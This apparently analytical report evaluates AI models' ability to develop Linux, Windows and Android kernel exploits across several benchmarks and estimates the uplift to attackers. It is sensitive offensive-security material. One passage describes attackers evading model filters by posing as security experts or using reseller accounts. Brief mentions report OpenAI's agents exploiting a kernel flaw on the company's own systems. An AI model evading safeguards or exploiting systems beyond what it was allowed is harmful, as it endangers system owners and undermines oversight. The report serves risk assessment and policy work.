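The benchmark checks the result from outside the agent's program. For the heap tasks, it plants random values in kernel memory and tests whether the agent has read or replaced them. The values change every time the machine starts, so the agent can't pass by crashing the kernel or repeating an old answer.

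Claude Opus 4.6, a public Anthropic model, got the best results. It solved 14 of the 25 tasks when given the fix and a description of the flaw, and 23 when given a sample program that triggered the flaw. Without the sample, it caused a kernel fault in 21 tasks, seven more than it solved, so finding the trigger was not its only difficulty.

These results come from one attempt per task, and they can vary a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 12 Linux tasks with the sample in the main test, then between 8 and 13 in each of five repeats. It solved 21 of the 25 at least once in those repeats. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, another agent program, with the same instructions, tools and samples. A developer who tries only one agent program could therefore seriously underestimate a model.

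The 20 Windows tasks are closer than the 20 Linux tasks to what attackers choose to exploit. At least 12 of the Windows flaws are in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, compared with at least one of the Linux flaws, CVE-2022-0185. Each Windows task asks the agent to write a chosen value to a chosen kernel address. Opus 4.6 solved one Windows task without a sample trigger and eight when given one.

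No model did better without a sample, and without one the models together exploited only two of the 20 flaws. Attackers have also exploited one of the two, CVE-2023-29360.

The paper warns against attributing the gap between the Linux and Windows results to the operating system, because the tasks also differ in the primitive, the tools, the checking method, the limit on the agent's actions and the availability of source code. Nearly all the flaws known to have been exploited are on the Windows side, so these differences also prevent a fair comparison between bounty flaws and the flaws attackers use. That comparison would need both kinds of flaw on the same system, with the same primitive as the goal.

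### From a crash to full control

Opus 4.6 looks much weaker on ExploitGym, where it solved only one of the 193 kernel tasks even though it again had a trigger for every flaw. The two benchmarks use different flaws, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the drop from 23 of 25 to 1 of 193 strongly suggests that much of the difficulty comes after the first primitive.

Wang and colleagues tested seven models on ExploitGym in May 2026. With defences off, GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks (11%) and Claude Mythos Preview solved 12 (6%). GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved one each, and the other three models solved none. Each model had one two-hour attempt per task, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could partly be luck.

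Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with defences on. GPT-5.5 solved 8 of the 22 tasks it had solved before, and Mythos Preview solved 3 of its 12. GPT-5.4 solved its single task again, and Opus 4.6 solved none.

These drops are hard to interpret because ExploitGym's defences include both KASLR and a block on user namespaces. If user namespaces were also blocked in the reruns, as the benchmark's list of defences suggests, some of the tasks the agents no longer solved may have been impossible for anyone. The agents sometimes got past KASLR by inferring addresses from side effects of the hardware's behaviour, but the results don't separate the two defences, so they don't show how well the AI systems deal with KASLR alone.

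The 11% could also understate GPT-5.5's ability with defences off. Unlike the kernelCTF flaws, the syzbot flaws don't all have a proven exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown. The time limit also mattered, since Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks across the whole benchmark when it had six hours per task, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Comparisons between the companies' models need some care. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that every model had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. Neither fact explains why Mythos Preview did worse than GPT-5.5 on kernels, since extra instructions would more likely help.

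### From a fix to full control

Testing the whole process on one set of flaws is a better way to estimate an AI system's chance of getting from a fix to full control than multiplying the results for each part. Multiplying K-Repro's 56% by ExploitGym's 11% gives about 6%, but the two tests used different models and different flaws, and a flaw that is easy to trigger may also be easier than average to exploit.

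In April 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the model started with 100 flaws, classified 40 as potentially exploitable, and built working privilege escalation exploits for more than half of those, or at least 21 of the original 100.

Either percentage could be misleading. "More than half" leaves out the 60 flaws the model rejected, some of which an expert might have exploited. "At least 21%" counts all 60 as failures, although many Linux flaws with CVE numbers probably can't give anyone root. The result is more useful as evidence of what the model can do on flaws it chooses itself. Some of its Linux exploits were difficult. Anthropic says the model exploited subtle race conditions and got past KASLR without human help.

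Xiao and colleagues' Windows test is better documented. It used 21 local privilege escalation flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. For each flaw, the AI system had the compiled code from before and after the fix, its function names, automatically reconstructed source code, and Microsoft's short public notice. The system could also run programs from an ordinary account on a vulnerable virtual machine.

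Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws, the first after 31 minutes and the last within six hours. It gained full control through eight of the flaws, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, crashed Windows through 15 flaws but didn't gain full control through any. In several attempts it found the kernel's address and could read and write kernel memory, but it couldn't combine these into a complete exploit.

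Opus 4.8 therefore did nearly as well as Mythos Preview by the measure K-Repro uses, and it might have passed some tasks on KEX-bench. But it scored zero on the measure that matters most to someone who has an ordinary account and wants control of the machine. A high score for crashes or single primitives is weak evidence that a model can write complete exploits.

KEX-bench appeared three months after this test but reports much lower scores for AI on Windows, mainly because it tested weaker models. It didn't include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. It also allowed only one attempt per task, while Xiao and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if any of three attempts worked.

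Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through at least one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers and attackers tend to manage, so a benchmark that includes only flaws people have chosen to exploit could miss others that AI systems can exploit.

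### Results since the summer

Stronger models have come out since these tests, but their makers have published little about kernels specifically. Anthropic first included ExploitGym in its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, which describes the model as substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows an improvement over Mythos 5 on ExploitGym. The text describes the result for browsers, kernels and other software together and gives no separate kernel figure.

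Even a kernel figure would not be exactly comparable with the May figures, because ExploitGym has shrunk from 898 tasks to 869, and its kernel tasks from 193 to 186. Anthropic also used the model under test to judge whether the exploits that model wrote had used the right flaw.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest public models as of December 2026, don't seem to have public kernel scores. An earlier version of Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. In May 2026, Mythos Preview achieved the benchmark's hardest goal, arbitrary code execution, on 21 of the 41 flaws.

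Kernel skills have probably improved over the same months, but browser scores don't reliably show how much. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 on browser tasks but did worse on kernel tasks.

The most impressive kernel result comes from outside the benchmarks. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published a run in which its agents found 948 Linux flaws and built root exploits for them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, names the model as GPT-6 Cyber and says the system identified 1,724 flaws in all and used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

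This run covered everything from finding a flaw to getting root. The system exploited 55% of the flaws it identified, but that figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 11% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym assigns each flaw, including some that may be unexploitable, while OpenAI's system could look for promising flaws anywhere in the kernel, as an attacker can. The run is strong evidence that the kernel scores from May are badly out of date, since no model then had solved more than 22 kernel tasks, even when given the triggers.

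### Published solutions in training data

An AI system that saw kernelCTF's published exploits during training could score well and still struggle with a new flaw.

Pu and colleagues checked for this by comparing flaws fixed before and after the model's knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024. The agent triggered 34 of the 58 older flaws (59%) and 22 of the 42 newer ones (52%). They found no statistically significant difference, but 100 flaws are too few to rule out a large one. By a standard calculation, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 26 percentage points higher on the older flaws to 14 points higher on the newer ones.

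The success on newer flaws is more informative than the gap. The agent triggered more than half of them without having seen a published solution, so memory can't explain most of K-Repro's result. But this applies only to triggering a flaw, and remembering a published method would probably help more with a complete exploit, which involves many more decisions.

ExploitGym's rule against known public exploits and its limits on internet access make direct copying harder, but they are less effective if a model remembers the main idea of a published exploit and writes its own version. This problem should affect the syzbot tasks less, because complete exploits for those flaws are much less likely to be public.

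KEX-bench's random values prevent an agent from reusing an old answer, but the agent may still know from its training how someone exploited the flaw. Only three of the benchmark's 40 flaws became public after any model's documented knowledge cutoff, so the paper doesn't compare success on old and new flaws.

The Windows test best addresses the problem of copied solutions. All 21 flaws date from after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs, so Mythos Preview could not have learned its eight exploits from published solutions. Copying is an equally poor explanation for the results of OpenAI's November run, because the flaws in it were newly discovered.

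Models can also go beyond what people have published. Cheng and colleagues describe a browser flaw whose known public exploits depended on chance. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that worked almost every time. One of ExploitBench's creators had discussed the approach it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

Contamination will be harder to check as models get newer. Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, and developers had fixed every flaw in ExploitGym before the benchmark came out that May, so it contains no later flaws for comparison. Part of any improvement on ExploitGym since May could come from more published solutions in the training data, and measuring how much would require tests with newer flaws.

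AI systems can also use published exploits outside benchmarks. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents adapted a public exploit for CVE-2026-53362 on OpenAI's own systems.

### Breaking in through a different flaw

ExploitGym's scores count only break-ins through the assigned flaw. Of Mythos Preview's 226 break-ins, 69 used a different flaw, a smaller share than for GPT-5.5. These totals cover all the software in the benchmark, so they don't show how often this happened with kernels.

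The lower count is more useful to a defender who wants to know how urgent a particular flaw is. It is too strict for judging whether an AI system can break into a machine, because an attacker usually doesn't care which flaw works.

The higher count is also an imperfect measure because the test machines run old software, which often has several publicly known flaws. Wang and colleagues note that the agents may already have known about some of them. That knowledge would help against a server that nobody has updated for a year, but not against a fully patched one, where the AI system would have to find a new flaw.

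The scores also depend on how well the AI judges could tell which flaw an exploit had used. Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 exploits. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both times the Opus judge was wrong, it accepted an exploit that had used the wrong flaw. Only the Opus judge checked Mythos Preview's results, so Mythos Preview's scores may be slightly too high.

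### Restarts and repeated attempts

All of these tests let the AI system crash a machine and continue with a fresh one, and the systems depended on this. K-Repro's agent tried an average of 7.4 programs per flaw, and only six of its 56 successes came on the first try. KEX-bench counts a task as solved if any of the agent's submissions passes.

Restarts are realistic during exploit development, because attackers can practise on their own copy of the target, but a test that ends at that stage is unrealistic. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt each finished Windows exploit and ran it on a new virtual machine that the AI system had never touched. This comes closer to a real attack than ExploitGym does, but it doesn't measure how often the exploit works.

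Restarting the whole task also raises scores. It increased K-Repro's total from 56 flaws to 64. On KEX-bench, GPT-5.4's total was about ten Linux tasks in an average run and 21 across all five runs. Single-attempt scores therefore understate what a user could get from the same model by retrying. Extra attempts can be cheap, since trying all 100 kernelCTF flaws once with K-Repro cost about $400.

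## What the scores say about help to attackers

GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws with defences off, but that number alone doesn't measure the AI system's uplift, meaning how much it would add to what an attacker can already do. A surveillance vendor whose staff could exploit the same 22 flaws would only save time. A criminal who couldn't exploit any of them might gain nothing if the hard part of the crime is getting into the victim's network. The scores therefore matter most if the consequence claim is true and a shortage of exploit-writing skill is what holds attackers back.

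### How scarce the skill has been

Attacks on known flaws provide the best support for the consequence claim. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but they consider exploit development the step historically "most bottlenecked by scarce reverse engineering expertise". They cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In their own tests, Mythos Preview cut exploit development to hours.

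One of their other examples is weaker. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix in 2017, but its makers used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the delay doesn't measure how long anyone needed to write one. The case better illustrates attackers copying other people's work.

The extra speed helps an attacker more when the target gets its patches quickly. Xiao and colleagues use the timetable of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, which offers a fix to 90% of enrolled machines within about seven days and forces a restart on day 11. An attacker who needs a month to write an exploit would find few of those machines still vulnerable, while one who needs a day could attack many of them. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones in the Android study, so using AI to write the exploit in a day instead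 of a month would lengthen the attack period by only about a fifth, from about 151 days to about 180.

Copy Fail was a crude test of whether a lack of kernel skill limits attacks on servers. Its public script let anyone with an account on an unpatched Linux machine exploit the flaw without that skill. If the lack of skill had been holding criminals back, attacks should have risen sharply. According to Particle News, Microsoft saw limited activity, mostly testing, and no later report seems to describe a large wave of attacks.

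This is only weak evidence against the consequence claim, because Microsoft reported within days of the disclosure and victims rarely publish how an intruder who already had an account became root. Still, it suggests that many criminals either had no use for a kernel exploit or already had another way to get what they wanted.

Prices could be a better test, because buyers should pay less for exploits that AI makes easy to produce, but the public evidence is limited. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) puts a value of $250,000 on a chain of three Chrome flaws that the security company XBOW built in six days with AI help. A single figure can't show whether prices are falling, and this one is for a browser chain that runs code on Windows. A series of comparable prices for Linux or Android kernel exploits from before and after 2026 would be much more informative.

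### What each group could gain

Surveillance vendors already have the skill, so for them AI uplift would mean more exploits per engineer or faster replacement of exploits that defenders catch. Ideally, we would measure how many weeks a vendor's team takes to replace a lost kernel exploit with and without AI. No vendor seems to have published anything like this.

There is some evidence from other skilled teams. OpenAI reports that engineers at the security company Trail of Bits took less than a day to build a fuzzing lab with its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. A fuzzing lab searches for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. The engineers estimate that building it would ordinarily take at least several weeks. That is a large gain, but it concerns finding flaws rather than exploiting them, and the report comes from the company that makes the model.

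Lee's work on the traffic-control exploit, as he describes it, is closer to a vendor's. STAR Labs explains that Lee used AI to finish and improve the exploit quickly, with less emphasis on understanding every part from the ground up than in an earlier kernel project. A vendor under pressure from customers might make the same choice, but it might later have to understand the exploit properly to make it work on dozens of phone models.

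Benchmarks can also understate how much AI systems help experts. Wang and colleagues point out that sophisticated attackers could turn an AI system's partial attempts into working exploits. ExploitGym counts a nearly complete exploit as a failure, even though that exploit might save an expert weeks of work.

The rest of the exploit chain limits the gain. At a rough guess from the documented attacks, the kernel stage takes a third of the effort of writing a browser exploit chain. At that share, if AI did all the kernel work without any staff effort, the same staff could build 1.5 times as many chains. They could build 1.1 times as many if the kernel stage takes only a tenth of the effort, and three times as many if it takes two-thirds. Even a 10% increase could matter to a company with customers waiting.

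State espionage groups have less need for kernel exploits to get into networks. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least 10 of 2025's zero-days to Chinese groups, which concentrated on network devices that defenders find hard to monitor. Uplift for these groups would mostly mean finding flaws in such devices sooner or exploiting known flaws before owners patch them, and a kernel score doesn't directly measure either ability.

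Charrier and colleagues see more Chinese groups exploiting known flaws soon after disclosure. They think the groups may be developing exploits and sharing them with one another faster. Sharing alone could explain much of the increase, so the increase isn't good evidence of help from AI.

Criminals who attack Linux servers can usually wait for someone else to publish an exploit, so an AI system would most clearly help them by removing that wait. For CVE-2024-1086, about eight weeks passed between the fix and the public exploit. An AI system that could write the exploit in a day would have let criminals attack during most of those eight weeks, when more servers were unpatched.

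Attackers could probably afford AI-written kernel exploits, since recent ones cost roughly $1,300 to $2,000 each. OpenAI's whole Linux run cost $1.2 million, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), but a criminal who needs only one exploit could stop much earlier. The main obstacle is access, since the models that produced these results were not publicly available during the tests.

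Criminals can also exploit flaws that other people find with AI. Researchers found Copy Fail after pointing an AI model at the kernel for "about an hour", according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*. Across all software, the number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures that The Hacker News cites.

Newcomers have the most to gain because they start with the least skill. Anthropic says non-experts can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated flaws. Xiao and colleagues believe one person without specialised expertise can now turn a month's worth of patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

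Their Windows test only partly supports this, because it included no novices. The researchers had also prepared the code and testing tools, which a newcomer would have to set up, perhaps with an AI system's help. Besides the kernel exploit, the newcomer would need a way into the victim's machine, malware to run there, servers to control the malware and a way to collect money without getting caught.

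AI may soon supply some of the links a newcomer lacks, such as a browser exploit. XBOW built its Chrome chain with a model that anyone could get. But XBOW's researchers are professionals, so the six days they took don't show what a beginner could do.

A randomised trial would directly measure how much the AI system helps beginners. Researchers could give two groups of beginners the same unpatched practice machine, let only one group use the AI system, and count how many in each group get root. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for kernel exploits.

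### What 22 of 193 implies about phones

Combining ExploitGym's kernel score with Google's records can give an estimate of how many of spyware vendors' kernel targets GPT-5.5 could exploit. In its review of 2023, Google counted five Android zero-days that allowed local privilege escalation. One was in the upstream kernel, and four were in graphics drivers, which ExploitGym doesn't cover.

If GPT-5.5 does as well on attackers' upstream targets as it did on ExploitGym (11.4%), those targets add 2.3 percentage points (20% × 11.4%) to its overall success rate. The other 80% of targets are untested, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if GPT-5.5 fails on all of them, to about 82%, if it succeeds on all of them.

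The table repeats the calculation with other results for the upstream fifth. The figure with defences on assumes that GPT-5.5 would still fail the tasks it failed with defences off. The Android figure comes from the study in which AI agents exploited 17 of the 38 upstream flaws they could trigger from an app.

| Result used for upstream targets | Success on them | Range for all targets |
|---|---|---|
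| GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, defences on | 8 of 193 (4%) | 1–81% |
| GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, defences off | 22 of 193 (11%) | 2–82% |
| AI agents on virtual Android phones | 17 of 38 (45%) | 9–89% |
| A perfect score | 100% | 20–100% |

A better AI system raises both ends of the range but leaves it 80 percentage points wide. That width is more informative than either end because it shows how much of the answer depends on something the benchmark does not measure.

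Neither end of the range is likely. GPT-5.5 would have to fail on every driver flaw to be at the low end, including ones as easy as the Pixel 10 flaw that two researchers found in two hours, and succeed on every one to be at the high end, including flaws that defeat experts. We have no evidence that the midpoint of 42% is more likely than 20% or 60%, so it isn't an estimate either.

Even the width of the range is uncertain, because the one-in-five share comes from only five flaws. If those flaws were a random sample, the true upstream share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, and the range would be between 28 and 99 points wide. But the sample isn't random, because it includes only flaws that someone caught attackers using.

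The calculation also assumes that ExploitGym's conditions match an attacker's. The supplied triggers and the lack of a reliability requirement bias the 11% upward as an estimate for real attacks, while the two-hour limit and AI progress since May 2026 bias it downward.

A test on graphics drivers would narrow the range far more than another upstream benchmark would. Suppose an AI system exploited 30% of a good sample of graphics-driver flaws. The drivers would then contribute 80% × 30% = 24%, and the overall figure would be about 26%. Only the ordinary uncertainty in each number would remain.

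Even an exact success rate would not measure uplift. Attackers had exploited all five flaws by the end of 2023, long before GPT-5.5 existed, so the model would have given them no new ability against those targets whether its rate was 2% or 82%. For criminals who attack Linux servers, the range of possible rates would be narrow because nearly all their kernel targets are upstream. But a narrow range helps little in predicting harm when these criminals can download a working exploit.

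### How AI companies use exploit scores

According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one of Anthropic's primary reasons for first offering it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders, instead of releasing it generally. They were most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into primitives and combine the primitives into complete attacks.

When Anthropic made the decision, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model, so the company tested it by having it search for new flaws and exploit them. Cheng and colleagues treat later results from ExploitGym and similar tests as further evidence that exploit development will need much less expertise as models like this one spread. In May 2026, they expected that to happen within six to twelve months.

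The scores support that conclusion about skill fairly well. They support a forecast of harm much less strongly, partly because ExploitGym doesn't test stability, which Cheng and colleagues call critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

Their test on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, comes closer to measuring harm. In simulations of 12 real thefts that became public after January 1, 2026, Mythos Preview's exploits took a total of $35 million. Someone who exploits a smart contract gets the money directly, so success is easy to express in dollars. The value of a kernel exploit depends on whose machine the attacker is on and what else the attacker can do there.

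Wang and colleagues instead treat success on kernel tasks as an especially important sign of advanced exploitation ability, because the kernel's memory is hard to predict, races are hard to control, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong. On this view, a high kernel score is a reason to worry about what else the AI system can do, even if few attackers need kernel exploits. The argument depends on skill transferring to other targets, but not on bounty tasks resembling spyware.

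Companies also restrict who can use these abilities. OpenAI's default filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88.2% of the ExploitGym runs, and in the rest it never got past examining the target. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who tell an AI model that they are security experts, or who get anonymous access through resellers and automatically created accounts. The ExploitGym runs used ordinary prompts, so they can't show how well the filters would stop these attackers.

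OpenAI has also used exploit writing for defense. In its Linux run, agents wrote an exploit to prove that a flaw was serious and then wrote a patch. Human researchers review each exploit and patch before anything goes to the kernel's developers, according to The Hacker News. Any help a similar model gave attackers would shrink as those patches reached users, which is likely to happen much sooner on servers than on phones.

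### What attackers have done with AI so far

How attackers actually use AI also suggests where their bottlenecks are. In late 2025, AI made them more productive mainly at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

The May edition describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The flaw was an unsafe exception that the developer had written into the login rules. It involved no memory corruption and was not in the kernel. The attackers also needed a valid username and password.

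The criminals planned to use the exploit on many victims at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them. AI evidently helped them find and exploit a flaw but didn't make them good at running an attack.

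State groups were using AI for similar purposes. UNC2814 asked Google's Gemini to help find router software flaws that an outsider could exploit without logging in. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check sample exploits. APT45's work resembles the n-day work that kernel benchmarks test, but Google doesn't say that any of the flaws were in a kernel.

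The same report describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate a phone. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns. The malware relies on Android's accessibility features, and Google's description mentions no kernel exploit, so some phone attackers can apparently get useful access without one.

Later cases involve more automation. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI agents, with a person approving the agents' actions, to break into network edge systems and steal data. The criminals targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

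In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a tool called exploit_agent in the latest edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that the tool watched popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it automatically. Attackers are therefore already automating the step from patch to exploit that Xiao and colleagues measured, and they are doing it on web applications, which they can reach over the internet without first having an account.

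The closest case involving a kernel had no outside attacker. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that OpenAI's own agents exploited a Linux kernel flaw on the company's systems.

None of the attacks above is known to have involved an AI-written kernel exploit. One explanation is that these attackers had little need for one, which would count against the consequence claim for criminals and many state groups. Another is that the best models for kernel work were hard to get for most of 2026. Investigators may also have missed some cases. Google recognised AI's part in the criminals' zero-day from the script's textbook style, its many explanatory comments and a severity score the AI had made up. A spyware company's kernel exploit normally reaches a phone as compiled code, which contains no comments, so investigators could recover all of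 it without learning that AI had helped write it.
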